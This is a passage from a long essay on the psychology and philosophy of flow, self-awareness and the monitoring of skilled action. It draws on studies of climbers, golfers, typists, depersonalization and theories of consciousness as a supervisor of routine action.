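E measures how strong the person's habit of taking the action in that situation is, and it grows with the number of times they have taken it there. The function σ, called softmax, turns the scores of all the available actions into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose that, for the commuter whose firm has moved across town, E is 3 nats higher for the old exit than for the new one, while G is 2 nats worse. The old exit then scores 1 nat higher, so he takes it with a probability of e ÷ (e + 1), or about 0.73, although it no longer gets him to work.

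The climber chooses her movements mainly through G, because of where they will get her. Her habit is the mental one of becoming confident and attentive in a familiar setting. In *Flow and intuition*, Kotler, Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues (2025) contrast flow with reflexes. A hot stove makes people pull their hand away directly, whereas a cue in flow makes certain predictions more precise, and people then act on those predictions.

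After years of training, E and G favour the same actions. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues adopt an earlier proposal that effort is the gap between what people would do from habit and what the situation requires. If so, flow could feel effortless because that gap is small, even while the climber's forearms are burning.

### What the account explains and what it leaves open

The account explains well how flow ends. If the violinist plays a note slightly flat, she corrects it and stays in flow. If she plays a completely wrong note, she no longer knows what comes next, has to work out what to do, and becomes aware of herself again. A task that is too easy also ends flow, because the future becomes predictable enough to plan and attention is free for other things. The group extends the idea to choking under pressure, in which worry about what a performance will mean draws attention away from the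 performance itself. On this account, flow is enjoyable because people's confidence in a skill fades between sessions, so they are pleasantly surprised when the next one goes better than expected.

In this model, people start thinking about themselves again when practised action runs into trouble. Reflective self-awareness therefore has something like a supervisory role, but the model does not give that role to consciousness in general, since the violinist was conscious of the music before the wrong note. Mark Solms and Friston make the separate, broader claim that consciousness itself is linked to uncertainty.

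No experiment has tested this account of flow directly. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues expect detailed interviews to support it, but they built it partly from interviews in which people had already described flow this way. They also acknowledge that their diagram of the model does not show the shortened planning, one of the two things that are supposed to remove the self. *Strange attractors* (Kotler, Mannino and colleagues, 2026) makes flow part of a wider theory of meaningful experience and offers further predictions but no tests of them. Its claim that flow brings a heightened sense of agency is hard to reconcile with the results of the computer game, in which players felt most in control at slow speeds and most "in the zone" at medium speeds.

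Chess is a problem for the idea of shortened planning, because good players look several moves ahead and chess players were among the people whose descriptions gave rise to the concept of flow. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues could reply that planning a bishop's route does not involve picturing oneself, and they accept that people can think about other times without doing so. But then the chess player must forget himself because the game takes all his attention, which was Csikszentmihalyi's original explanation. The group treats flow as a bodily state and leaves open whether purely mental flow exists, yet the brain scans it cites in support include those from Ulm of people doing sums.

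A video game could separate the two explanations. Players could see either half a second or five seconds of the course ahead, with the speed adjusted so that both versions took the same amount of attention. If planning only a short way ahead reduces self-awareness regardless of how much attention the task takes, players should think about themselves more often in the version with the longer view.

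### The case that some self-awareness always remains

Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues describe the self-awareness that remains in flow with two terms from the philosopher Dorothée Legrand. The body is "transparent" when people experience the world through it, as when a climber feels the rock rather than her fingertips. It is "performative" when they experience it as what is acting. Both are present in ordinary life, but the group thinks the performative body becomes more prominent in flow. They cite, for example, David Sudnow, who wrote of improvising jazz, "I sing with my fingers". They suggest that the merging of action and awareness is this kind of bodily self-awareness, which would explain why researchers have had so much trouble distinguishing the merging from the loss of reflective self-consciousness.

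People in flow can also attend to their own bodies. A dancer can notice the angle of her hip by feeling it as something she is doing, rather than inspecting it as she would a chair. This would explain how Csikszentmihalyi's violinist can follow her fingers without having reflective thoughts about herself.

The philosophers Dan Zahavi and Shaun Gallagher hold more generally that every conscious experience, in flow or out of it, includes pre-reflective self-awareness. Zahavi writes that anything a person undergoes is, at least minimally, "given as my experience". He argues that reflection could not create this sense that the experience is one's own, and only makes explicit what was already there. Without it, he says, an absorbed reader's experience would belong to nobody until the reader stopped to think about it, which he finds absurd.

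Pain is one of their best examples, because people do not seem to notice a pain first and then work out whose it is. Gallagher makes a similar argument about the body. When people see their own crossed legs in a mirror, they see the legs as objects among others, but when they feel their legs crossed, they do not have to identify whose legs they are.

If Zahavi and Gallagher are right that losing pre-reflective self-awareness means losing consciousness, then the climber, who is clearly conscious, must still have it during flow.

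### The Danish String Quartet

The philosopher Simon Høffding wanted to know, among other things, whether musicians can lose even pre-reflective self-awareness when they are deeply absorbed. According to *Exploratory expertise and the dual intentionality of music-making*, he followed the Danish String Quartet for about eight years and interviewed its members for about twenty hours.

The book review *S. Høffding, A phenomenology of musical absorption* lists the five kinds of experience Høffding found. The quartet usually plays in "standard absorption", which covers a wide range. Players can also be frustrated, or their minds can wander. The two most unusual states are "absorbed not-being-there" and "ex-static absorption". Two of the players, the violinist Rune Tonsgaard Sørensen and the cellist Fredrik Schøyen Sjölin, have been so intensely absorbed that it resembled an "artistic blackout".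 In ex-static absorption, a player seems to watch himself from outside.

Høffding told the University of Oslo that reports of seeing oneself from outside conflict with phenomenology, the tradition in which Zahavi works. They also challenge the account given by Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues, because a musician who watches himself play is an object of his own attention while deeply absorbed. In the abstract of a talk there, Høffding speculates that superior control of the body frees these players to experiment with their own consciousness. If he is right, their playing is so secure that it no longer takes all their attention, and by a strict definition they may not be in flow.

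Blackouts raise the same question as the commuter's drive home, since a player who remembers nothing may have been aware at the time. Høffding (2018), in *Expertise, mind wandering, and amnesia*, doubts that the answer is "expertise-induced amnesia", the idea that experts remember little of what they do because they do it automatically. He concludes that this idea explains little about either expertise or intense absorption. But the interviews took place after the concerts, so they cannot show whether the players were unaware while playing or forgot afterwards.

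Absorption can also change quickly within a piece, which a single question about the whole concert would miss. *Framing a Phenomenological Mixed Method* describes a string quartet whose members rated their absorption in part of a concert after playing it. Two of them linked a drop in absorption to the change from a slow, intimate Beethoven variation to a loud, merry one. Their heart rates also changed, but the players were moving more, which could explain it.

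### An objection: the reports fit either answer

Sá Pereira (2026), in *For-me-ness*, accepts part of what the phenomenologists say. The climber sees a hold as up to her left and within reach, so her experience has a point of view. Afterwards she says "I saw the hold", and she is right. Neither fact shows that, while she was climbing, the experience also felt like hers. Sá Pereira thinks philosophers who start from the point of view and the later report go on to claim that she had this further feeling, without evidence.

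Reports of absorption cannot supply the evidence, because they fit both answers. If a climber says that she was completely gone and only the climbing was left, Sá Pereira can take her at her word, while Zahavi can say that she had no thoughts about herself but the experience was still tacitly hers.

Zahavi has faced a related complaint, known as the refrigerator objection. Someone might believe that a refrigerator's light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Likewise, people may find a sense of "mineness" whenever they reflect because reflecting produces it. Sartre's man counting cigarettes is open to the same doubt, since his prompt answer may show only that he was ready to become aware of his counting. Zahavi replies that the comparison treats self-awareness as a subject looking at an object, a view he rejects. Sá Pereira considers this reply an evasion, since it allows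 Zahavi to reinterpret any report of a lost self.

Sá Pereira also challenges Gallagher's claim about the body. Vibrating a tendon in someone's arm can make the person feel the arm moving when it is still. Bodily feelings can therefore be right or wrong about the body's position, just as sight can be about a cup's. The climber's sense of where her elbow is would then be information about an elbow and need not include a feeling that the elbow is hers.

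In place of mineness, Sá Pereira proposes two simpler processes. The brain unconsciously registers where things are relative to the eyes, head and hands, which gives experience its point of view. An experience feels like a person's own only when they also connect it with a lasting picture of themselves, for instance by remembering or deliberating about it. In flow this connection is weak, so the climber can be conscious of the rock with little or no sense that the experience is hers.

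One possible reply from Zahavi's side is that "mineness" is the form every experience has, rather than an additional feeling like the cold of the rock. A climber's report wouldn't list it as a separate feeling, just as a photograph's point of view isn't one of the things pictured. This reply protects the claim, but if mineness is present to the same degree in flow, boredom and toothache, it cannot help explain what is special about flow.

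Another reply is that Sá Pereira's account may be just as hard to refute, since any report of lost ownership can count as weak connection to the self. Memory also poses some difficulty for the account. One sign of connection that Sá Pereira names is storing an experience as part of one's own past, and climbers can often describe a route in detail afterwards, so much of the climb ought to have felt like theirs. Sá Pereira could answer that the sense of ownership arises when they remember the climb, but this is also difficult to test.

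Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues are in a better position than Zahavi because they make a riskier claim, that a bodily sense of skill and control becomes more prominent in flow than in everyday action. To test this, interviewers could ask climbers, immediately after a pitch and again after an easy walk, whether their movements had felt like something they were doing or something that was happening. Some existing reports count against the claim. The composer who said that his hand seemed "devoid of myself" had apparently lost the sense that is supposed to grow stronger. If many people in flow described their movements that way, the group would have to revise its account, but Zahavi would not have to revise his.

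The brain scans do not help decide between Zahavi and Sá Pereira. Sá Pereira cites reduced medial prefrontal activity in flow as indirect evidence against Zahavi, but activity there is a sign of reflective thoughts about oneself, which Zahavi already agrees stop during absorption.

We can assess step 4 of the argument for a supervisory consciousness without settling this dispute. The climber keeps a basic form of self-awareness if Zahavi is right and lacks it if Sá Pereira is right, but she is conscious either way. Both philosophers reject the assumption that a person who stops being aware of herself must have stopped being conscious.

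### Other ways of losing oneself

A third view is the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's self-model theory, which holds that there is no self apart from the brain's model of its own organism. People do not notice that it is a model, so they take its content to be themselves. Metzinger calls this "transparency", a term Legrand uses differently. At its simplest, the model gives people a body to identify with, a location and a weak first-person perspective. Richer versions add the sense of being someone who knows things and directs their own attention.

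Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues borrow this scheme and equate its simplest level with pre-reflective self-awareness. They place flow a little higher, because the climber keeps her know-how and sense of control even though she has stopped thinking about herself. Metzinger, unlike Zahavi, thinks the sense of ownership could be lost. In his view the brain constructs that sense and can also fail to construct it, so a person might go on perceiving the world without feeling that the experience was theirs.

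Depersonalization is the most likely example. People with this condition feel detached from their thoughts, bodies or actions. Sá Pereira quotes one patient as saying, "I watch my hands move, but it doesn't feel like I'm doing it". Zahavi argues that such a remark makes sense only if actions normally feel like one's own. But the patient may instead have gained an unusual feeling of strangeness, in which case the remark would not show that healthy people constantly feel ownership.

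Sá Pereira supports this argument with a dilemma from the philosopher Franz Knappik. If mineness belongs to every experience and cannot fail, its failure cannot explain depersonalization, and if it can fail, it does not belong to every experience.

In *Losing Ourselves*, Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020) use active inference to compare depersonalization with the selflessness that some meditators seek. They think the sense of self depends on how much control people expect to have over what happens to them. Someone who suffers severe, prolonged pain and cannot stop it may lose confidence in every course of action. Their feelings go numb, and the world looks flat because nothing in it prompts them to act.

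A person meditating on the breath learns nearly the opposite. When an itch comes, she watches it without scratching and feels somewhat less compelled to act on it. With practice she gains control over what moves her to act, and she comes to see her urges and feelings as passing events rather than parts of a fixed self. Deane and colleagues therefore attribute two similar reports of losing oneself to a loss of control in one case and a gain in the other.

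By that measure flow is closer to meditation, since the climber feels capable and enjoys herself. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues also suggest that flow, meditation and psychedelic states all bring people's time horizon closer to the present. But the meditator watches her own mind, which would probably end flow, and she lets urges pass that a climber would have to act on.

Flow and depersonalization affect self-awareness in nearly opposite ways. A climber in flow has few thoughts about herself, but her movements usually feel like hers. A depersonalized person may watch himself constantly while his movements feel as if they belong to someone else. If both descriptions are accurate, a person can have little reflective self-awareness and keep the sense of ownership, or the reverse. A questionnaire that asks only whether people "lost themselves" would group the two states together.

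However, control may be too simple an explanation for depersonalization. Some patients feel unreal while the world looks normal to them, others feel normal while the world looks unreal, and many have only a few of the possible symptoms. Sá Pereira takes this variety as evidence that several partly independent processes have failed, which is harder to explain by the loss of mineness or control alone.

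## Whether skilled people still monitor what they do

A climber who has stopped thinking about herself may still be checking how she climbs. According to steps 2 and 3 of the argument, performance does not suffer when self-awareness falls, so practised action does not need whatever was lost. Some philosophers and psychologists go further and think that attention to a practised movement makes it worse, which would mean that the climber does well partly because she has stopped supervising her hands and feet.

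### Acting without thinking

In 1986 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, described five stages in becoming an expert. A beginner follows rules, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. An expert driver has met so many situations that they can respond suitably to each new one without following rules or deliberating. The brothers thought experts might deliberate to improve, but saw no place for it while performance was going well.

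Hubert Dreyfus used the example of Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who became unable to make easy throws to first base but could still make difficult plays that left him no time to think. Dreyfus thought Knoblauch's throwing had failed because he had begun to think about it. But it could equally be that he began to think about his throwing because it had started to go wrong.

### Golfers who had to attend to their swing

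Experiments can separate the two readings by controlling what skilled people attend to. Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002), in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive*, asked 21 experienced student golfers to putt towards a square of tape 1.2 to 1.5 metres away on an indoor carpet. For one set of 20 putts, the golfers had to say "stop" the moment the club came to rest, which made them attend to the swing. For another, they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" whenever they heard a particular one.

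The golfers left the ball 13.7 cm from the target on average while listening for tones, about as close as in 20 earlier practice putts (15.1 cm), and 19.4 cm away while monitoring their swing. They evidently had attention to spare for the tones, though they may still have been attending to the putt. Golfers who putted less accurately also missed more tones, which Beilock and colleagues take as a sign that these golfers were giving more attention to their putting.

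In a second experiment, ten experienced soccer players and ten novices, all right-footed, dribbled a ball around six cones using one foot at a time. They either listened for the word "thorn" or kept track of which side of the foot was touching the ball. The table gives their average times in seconds.

| | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
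| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

Paying attention to the foot slowed the experienced players when they used the right foot, which they had practised with more, and helped them when they used the left. The groups were small, but differences between people cannot easily explain why the same players showed opposite effects with their two feet.

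However, the instructions may have been part of the problem. Golfers who listened for the moment their club stopped were attending to something that could no longer affect the putt, because the ball had left the club by then. In a 2011 study by the psychologists John Toner and Aidan Moran, expert golfers chose which fault in their technique to fix, and they putted as well as before. Monitoring may do harm mainly when someone else decides what the expert should monitor.

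Other researchers have compared attention to one's body, such as the arms during a golf swing, with attention to the effect of a movement, such as the path of the club. Seven meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments, found an advantage for attending to the effect. McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, reanalysed the most comprehensive of the seven, correcting for researchers' and journals' likely preference for publishing positive results. The average advantage during performance fell from 0.26 standard deviations to 0.01, and the data were 5.75 times as likely if there was no advantage as if there was one.

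The effects also varied between experiments, and McKay and colleagues could not explain why. Expertise may be one reason. *The farther, the better*, a meta-analysis from 2025, concludes that experienced people perform better when they attend to the effects of their movements, but finds no evidence of a benefit for novices. This agrees with the soccer experiment, although publication bias could have inflated the benefit for experienced people too. The evidence for the general advice to keep one's mind off one's body is weaker than the advice's popularity among coaches suggests.

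### What golfers remember of a putt

Beilock and Carr reported in 2001 that expert golfers remember less than novices about how they made a putt. When golfers wrote down what they had done on their last putt, novices listed about two more mechanical steps than experts, such as how they positioned their hands. Beilock and Carr inferred that experts no longer attend to each step. People draw a similar inference when the commuter cannot remember his drive.

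A later study from the same group, *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, combined the memory test with a second task. Experienced golfers putted as accurately while listening for a word as they did without that task, and afterwards recognised more of the words they had heard than novices did. But when they used an S-shaped, oddly weighted putter, they remembered their putts in detail, and the second task made them less accurate. The unfamiliar putter brought their attention back to the stroke, as the supervisory theory would predict.

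The memory test is open to doubt. Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson (2016), in *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, point out that Beilock and Carr told golfers to describe the putt so that a friend could reproduce it. That instruction invites golfers to explain how to putt rather than report what they were thinking. Experts may have left out details that seemed too obvious to mention, or forgotten some before they started writing.

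Describing a stroke can make skilled golfers worse at it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance* (2008), golfers learned an unusual putt, then either described their actions in detail or did an unrelated verbal task. Among the better golfers, those who had described their putting found it harder to regain their earlier standard. Less skilled golfers showed no such effect. Divided attention during the stroke did not cause the harm, since the golfers described the putt between attempts. The researchers suggest that memory for facts competes with memory for movements.

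### Choking under pressure

People choke when pressure to do well makes them perform below their ability. *Pressure in the spotlight* (2026) describes two nearly opposite explanations. According to explicit monitoring theories, pressure makes people attend to the steps of a skill they normally perform without such attention. According to distraction theories, worry takes away attention that the task needs. Only the first explanation supports the idea that experts perform better when they don't supervise their actions, because the second implies that experts need attention to perform well.

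In Beilock's laboratory, a cash reward and an audience made expert golfers about 20 per cent less accurate on short putts, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Science of Choking Under Pressure*. Either theory could explain this drop. In 2001, Beilock and Carr had tested the theories against each other by varying how people trained. According to Scientific American, 54 novices practised putting in one of three ways: normally, while doing a distracting second task, or in front of a camera after hearing that a golf professional would judge the recording.

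Under pressure, people who had trained normally or with a distraction got worse at putting, but those who had trained in front of the camera did not. If distraction caused choking, training with a distraction should have protected people from it. Practice at being self-conscious protected them instead, which suggests that the others choked because they were watching themselves.

The result does not hold for every skill. In Beilock's experiments with mental arithmetic, pressure hurt performance only on difficult problems that people had not practised much, as distraction theories predict. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) argue that the kind of pressure also matters. In their experiments, people learned to sort patterns into categories. A reward for doing well hurt learning when people could put the sorting rule into words, and being filmed hurt it when they could not.

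*Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, reports that over the past decade researchers have increasingly used distraction to explain choking under pressure. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* reports that monkeys, like people, did worse when reaching for unusually large rewards. This is also a problem for the theory that choking comes from explicit monitoring of one's technique, because a monkey is unlikely to be reflecting on its technique. At least some choking probably has a simpler cause.

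Professionals may rarely choke. *Performance under pressure in skill tasks* examined almost a year of tournament darts and found that nearly all of the 83 players threw better under pressure. Players who fall apart under pressure may never become professionals, so the finding is weak evidence of how pressure affects ordinary skilled people, but it does make choking a poor guide to how experts normally perform.

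### Experts who think while they perform

Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, argues in *Choking Under Pressure* (The Brains Blog, 2016) that experts can and often do perform at their best while consciously thinking about what they are doing. The marathon swimmer who told Csikszentmihalyi's interviewers that she thought about her stroke during a 24-hour race would be an example, but one cannot tell from such interviews whether the thoughts helped.

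Arsal and colleagues asked 52 golfers to say aloud whatever they were thinking from the moment they picked up the ball, without explaining any of it. The better golfers voiced about six relevant thoughts per putt, and the less skilled golfers about four. If expert putting were automatic, the better golfers should have had less to report.

Some of the extra thoughts were about strategy, such as the length of the putt and how hard to hit it. The better golfers had about 1.5 strategic thoughts per putt and the others 0.7. Both groups had less than one thought per putt about the mechanics of the swing, and they did not differ reliably. Better golfers also reported more thoughts when the task was less routine, with more on long putts than short ones and more on the first putt from a new spot than on a second putt from the same spot.

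The better golfers voiced 46 per cent more thoughts, partly because they took 22 per cent longer over each putt, about 22 seconds against 18. They may also have had a richer vocabulary for golf. Thinking aloud made the putts slower but not less accurate, which suggests that it did not interfere much with the skill.

These findings are easier to reconcile with Dreyfus than Arsal and colleagues suggest. Most of those 22 seconds came before the club moved, so the golfers may have thought hard about the putt and then made the stroke without thinking. But thinking beforehand is enough to weaken step 3. Waterman's outfielder needed to choose where to stand before he could catch the ball on instinct, and a golfer needs to judge the distance before swinging without thought.

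Laboratory putting leaves out much of this preparation. In one of Beilock's experiments, golfers made all 260 putts from the same place. In others, she and her colleagues excluded the first 20 or 55 putts from the results as practice, whereas a golfer on a real course gets one attempt from each spot. *Expertise in green reading* notes that golfers make key decisions before the stroke, when they read the slope of the green, and that researchers know little about the thinking involved. On a flat carpet golfers have almost nothing to read, and with so little changing from putt to putt, the task becomes more like a routine.

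In *Cognition in Skilled Action*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain (2016) propose a "meshed" account, in which people use deliberate control mostly for the strategic side of a task and leave much of the movement to automatic processes, because the movement depends on relations that stay fairly stable. For example, a driver can leave braking to routine because the pedal works the same way every day, but still has to think about the traffic ahead because it changes.

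Their account fits the golfers' reports well, and it gives the commuter a reason to pay attention even though his driving is highly practised. The boundary between strategy and movement is less clear. A violinist who softens one note for expression, for example, is making a strategic choice about a very small movement.

K. Anders Ericsson, one of Arsal's co-authors, had a different reason for expecting experts to keep thinking. He argued that people who cycle to work let it become automatic once they can do it well enough. People who want to become experts, in climbing for example, try to keep control of the details even after years of practice, because they need to notice what they are doing to improve.

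### Typists and the screen

Typing provides better evidence about monitoring than golf does, because a computer can record every keystroke and change what the typist sees. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump did so in the research Frith described, secretly altering what typists saw of their own typing. The aim was to break the normal link between what typists see and what their fingers feel (Medical Xpress, 2010).

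Logan and Crump ran three experiments, which differed in what they asked the typists and when. In the first, typists judged their performance as a whole at the end. They mostly took the blame for errors that the computer had inserted and the credit for words that it had corrected. In the second, they judged each word immediately after typing it, which left little time to forget, and they misjudged the words in the same way.

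In the third experiment, the researchers told the typists that the computer might insert or correct errors. The typists then became fairly good at recognising inserted errors as the computer's work, but they still tended to take credit for its corrections. In all three experiments, they slowed down only after their own errors, whatever the screen showed.

Logan and Crump explain this with two control processes, which they call loops. The outer loop turns what the typist wants to write into words and checks the screen. The inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and checks the finger movements. When the computer corrected an error, the inner loop registered the wrong keystroke, but the outer loop registered the right word on the screen, and the typists based their reports on the screen.

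The third experiment complicates the idea that typists have no conscious access to their keystrokes. Once warned that the screen might be wrong, they could often tell that an error was not theirs. They may have had some sense of what their fingers were doing all along and relied on the screen because it is normally correct. The errors that the program corrected are better evidence of monitoring without awareness, since typists still claimed those words as their own after the warning.

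The slowing might not be a sign of monitoring. A wrong keystroke could leave the fingers in an awkward position, which would delay the next one even if nothing had detected the error. The study by Pinet and Nozari is harder to explain this way, because their typists responded to errors by pressing backspace and then denied having made or corrected a mistake.

The two loops may also explain why attention can harm a practised movement. In 2009 Logan and Crump asked skilled typists to type only the letters in a word that belonged to one hand. Their typing became much slower and less accurate. Showing the same letters in a different colour, so that typists could pick them out without thinking about their hands, did not disrupt their typing. Logan and Crump propose that the outer loop has to slow the inner one down to monitor it. Golfers who had to say "stop" may have performed worse for the same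 reason.

Skilled typists do not know the keyboard layout very well. In *Do you know where your fingers have been* (2010), they judged the direction from one key to another. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could look at it or type the letters first. They could type a key that they could not easily locate in thought. The checking that Logan and Crump described depended on typists' fingers, so a person can monitor an action using information that they cannot readily put into words.

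### Brain signals after an error

Electrical recordings could show whether the brain registers mistakes that people do not report. Within about a tenth of a second of a wrong response, a negative wave called the error-related negativity usually appears over the midline at the front of the head. A slower positive wave, the error positivity, follows it. Datta and colleagues cite studies in which the P300, a wave with similar timing, was larger when people noticed that they had pressed a button by mistake.

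In 2001 the psychologist Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues compared noticed and unnoticed errors by asking people to look away from a light that appeared suddenly at one side. People often glance towards the light first, then correct the movement so quickly that they never notice the error. The early negative wave followed both kinds of error, but the later positive wave was much larger after noticed errors. The brain seems to detect an error before the person becomes aware of it.

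However, these participants slowed down on the next trial only after errors they had noticed, whereas Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after errors they did not acknowledge. The difference may come from the timescale. A typist's next keystroke follows within a fraction of a second, and slowing there could be an automatic reaction in the fingers. Waiting longer before responding to the next light could be a deliberate attempt to be careful.

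Researchers have also challenged the finding about the early wave. People asked to report their errors often stay silent when they are unsure, so researchers may count half-noticed errors as unnoticed. Shani Shalgi and Leon Deouell dealt with this by having people bet on whether each response had been correct. Among the responses people were confident about, the early wave appeared after errors they knew about but not after errors they had missed. Dumsky and colleagues' finding that people can be aware of an error without the wave makes it less likely that the wave is the source of awareness.

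The early wave therefore cannot settle whether the brain monitors errors that people miss. If Nieuwenhuis and colleagues are right, the brain does so routinely, but if Shalgi and Deouell are right, the recordings give no reason to think so. The later wave follows awareness more consistently, but it may result from noticing the error. The typists are better evidence for unnoticed monitoring, because their behaviour changed in response to mistakes they denied making.

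### When checking one's own mind becomes a routine

The typists check their finger movements. People also check their own minds, for instance when they notice that their attention has drifted and bring it back. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, proposes that this kind of metacognition can become automatic with practice, as typing does.

The model builds on theories of skill by the psychologists Paul Fitts and John Anderson and has three stages. Someone learning to meditate might begin with an instruction in words, such as "when you notice a thought, return to the breath", which they have to remember and make an effort to follow. With practice they link the instruction to the situations in which it applies. In the last stage, the instruction has become an "if this happens, do that" rule, which the mind carries out quickly and without words. Conway-Smith calls this change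 proceduralization.

Such a routine differs from a habit in the narrow sense, because Conway-Smith counts monitoring as a skill only if people can adapt it to new circumstances. A meditator who turned attention back to the breath while crossing a busy road would not be adapting the routine, and so would lack the skill.

In this model, practice makes monitoring more automatic while making people aware of more in their own minds. Training lowers what Conway-Smith calls the metacognitive threshold, the minimum strength a thought or feeling needs before a person can notice it. An experienced meditator would notice fainter irritations than a beginner and respond to them with less deliberate effort.

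Conway-Smith supports the theory with computer models and existing studies of mental training, and proposes experiments that could refute it. Those studies show that people get better at monitoring their minds with training. It is harder to show that the monitoring has become automatic, because people might improve by choosing better strategies that they still apply deliberately. One test would be to give trained people a demanding second task, as Beilock and colleagues did with golfers, and see whether they still caught their minds wandering as often as before.

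If the model is right, a climber in flow could keep bringing her attention back to the rock without deciding to or thinking about herself, and her lateral prefrontal cortex might well be active as she did so. Her good performance would then be little evidence about whether skilled action needs supervision, because she would be supervising it all along. Anyone who holds that consciousness exists to supervise routines has to explain which corrections require awareness, since typists can correct a word and sincerely deny it.

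## Theories of consciousness as a supervisor of routine processes

Theorists who see consciousness as a supervisor usually limit that role to situations that no practised routine covers. The idea goes back at least to the psychologist and philosopher William James in 1890. Later theorists differ mainly on what consciousness does in those situations.

### James and the loaded dice

James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* against the theory that people are conscious automata. The biologist Thomas Huxley had compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which sounds as the engine works but has no influence on the machinery.

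James replied that the human brain needs consciousness to guide it. The lower parts of the nervous system do a few things reliably. The cerebral hemispheres can respond to tiny differences between situations, but this makes them unstable, so a slight cause can tip them either way. James compared the behaviour of such a brain to endless throws of dice and proposed that consciousness loads the dice by strengthening the nerve currents that serve the person's interests and weakening the others. He thought it could not produce anything absolutely new.

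James wrote that consciousness is "only intense when nerve-processes are hesitant", as before a dangerous leap, and that it "sinks to a minimum" in rapid habitual action. He took this as evidence that consciousness steers the brain, because the pattern would make no sense if consciousness did nothing.

Huxley could have answered that consciousness would follow the same pattern if it were a by-product of hesitation, just as a locomotive may whistle loudest on a steep hill. James had a better argument, which was that people generally enjoy what is good for them and find burns and suffocation painful, and natural selection could not have matched feelings to benefits and harms if feelings had no effects. But this shows at most that feelings influence behaviour, not that consciousness supervises routines.

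The theory also ties consciousness too strictly to hesitation. A climber in flow nearly always knows what to do next, yet she is vividly conscious. Difficulty would describe her situation better than hesitation.

### How routines compete

Norman and Shallice set out in 1980 to explain how people can do most things without deliberate attention and still override a routine when they need to. Their model has four main parts.

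The basic unit is a schema, a stored program for an action such as braking. Schemas are organised in layers. When a person starts to drive, a "source schema" for driving activates the schemas for steering, accelerating and overtaking, which in turn activate smaller ones such as signalling.

Each schema also has trigger conditions, and it receives more activation the better the situation matches them. For example, brake lights on the car ahead raise the activation of the braking schema. A schema takes control of action once its activation passes a threshold.

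Norman and Shallice call the competition between schemas "contention scheduling". Schemas that need the same muscles or mental processes inhibit one another, while compatible ones can run together. Typing "very" requires the left index finger for both the v and the r, so those two movements compete, but the middle finger can start moving towards the e while the index finger is still on its way to the v.

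Finally, a supervisory attentional system monitors what is going on and raises or lowers the activation of particular schemas. It never selects an action directly. In its simplest form, the model can be written as a sum:

activation = support from the source schema + match with the trigger + motivation + attention − inhibition from rivals

Invented figures can illustrate the case of the commuter whose firm has moved across town. An exit needs a total of at least 6 to be selected. His driving schema gives each exit 3 units. The old exit gains 5 more because it matches a well-practised trigger, while the new one gains only 2. The totals are 8 and 5, so he takes the old exit. If he keeps the new office in mind, attention might subtract 3 from the old exit and add 2 to the new one. The totals are then 5 and 7, so he drives past the old exit and takes the new one. But if his thoughts return to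 the quarrel just before the old exit, the totals go back to 8 and 5, and he turns off there.

As an example, Norman and Shallice reported that one of them had decided not to take another bite of a rich dessert and, after a brief lapse of attention, found that he had eaten it.

The model also explains a strange combination of symptoms in some patients with frontal lobe damage, who cannot stop what they have been doing but are also easily distracted. When the rule in a card-sorting test changes, they keep sorting by the old one even when told that they are wrong. Both symptoms would follow from losing the supervisory system. Without it, nothing can hold back a schema that is much more active than the rest, and when several are about equally active, small changes in the surroundings determine which one is selected.

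In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, Cooper and Shallice later built a computer model of the competition between schemas and related it to everyday lapses and to breakdowns after brain damage. This work is good evidence that routine action and its supervision are separate, but neither the model nor the patient evidence shows that supervision has to be conscious.

### When supervision is needed

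Norman and Shallice list five kinds of task that seem to need deliberate attention:

- planning or making a decision
- troubleshooting, when something unexpected goes wrong with an action already under way
- carrying out a sequence of actions that is new or poorly learned
- doing something dangerous or technically difficult
- overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

In Norman and Shallice's model, the commuter's usual drive needs no supervision until he has to pass the old exit or a lorry pulls out. The climber needs supervision throughout, however long she has practised, because her route is dangerous and technically difficult. Norman and Shallice suggest that many sports and games attract people because they demand so much supervision, which players experience as concentration. Citing flow as an example of skilled action without supervision therefore contradicts the best-known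 model of supervision.

Supervision is slow, makes people less responsive to fine detail in their surroundings, and forces them to act one step at a time. For example, Logan and Crump found that attending to which hand typed each letter disrupted typists' performance.

Shallice is more cautious about how this system relates to consciousness than the usual summaries suggest. Although he and Norman wrote of "deliberate conscious control", which seems to equate the supervisor with consciousness, they declined to discuss how consciousness corresponds to the mechanisms in their model. They assumed only that the supervisory system can have access to information about which schemas are in control, and that people use this information when they reflect on what they are doing. They also described an athlete who attends to the opponent while fully aware of hitting the ball automatically, and who is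 therefore conscious of an action that the supervisory system is not directing.

Shallice (1978), in *The dominant action system*, offered an "information-processing approach to consciousness". Jack and Shallice (2001), in *Introspective physicalism as an approach to the science of consciousness*, proposed looking for tasks in which people must be aware of a stimulus to act on it intentionally. As a first account of the processes involved, they put forward a framework that Shallice had published in 1988. This ties awareness to a kind of processing that people need for intentional action, but it does not go as far as equating consciousness with the supervisory system.

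### Trouble, surprise and interruption

The psychologist George Mandler, whom Norman and Shallice cite on troubleshooting, argued in 1975 that consciousness is useful in two situations. One is choice, because people can hold several possible actions in mind and compare their likely results. The other is repair, as when a driver who normally gives no thought to the brake pedal can think of nothing else once it sinks to the floor without slowing the car.

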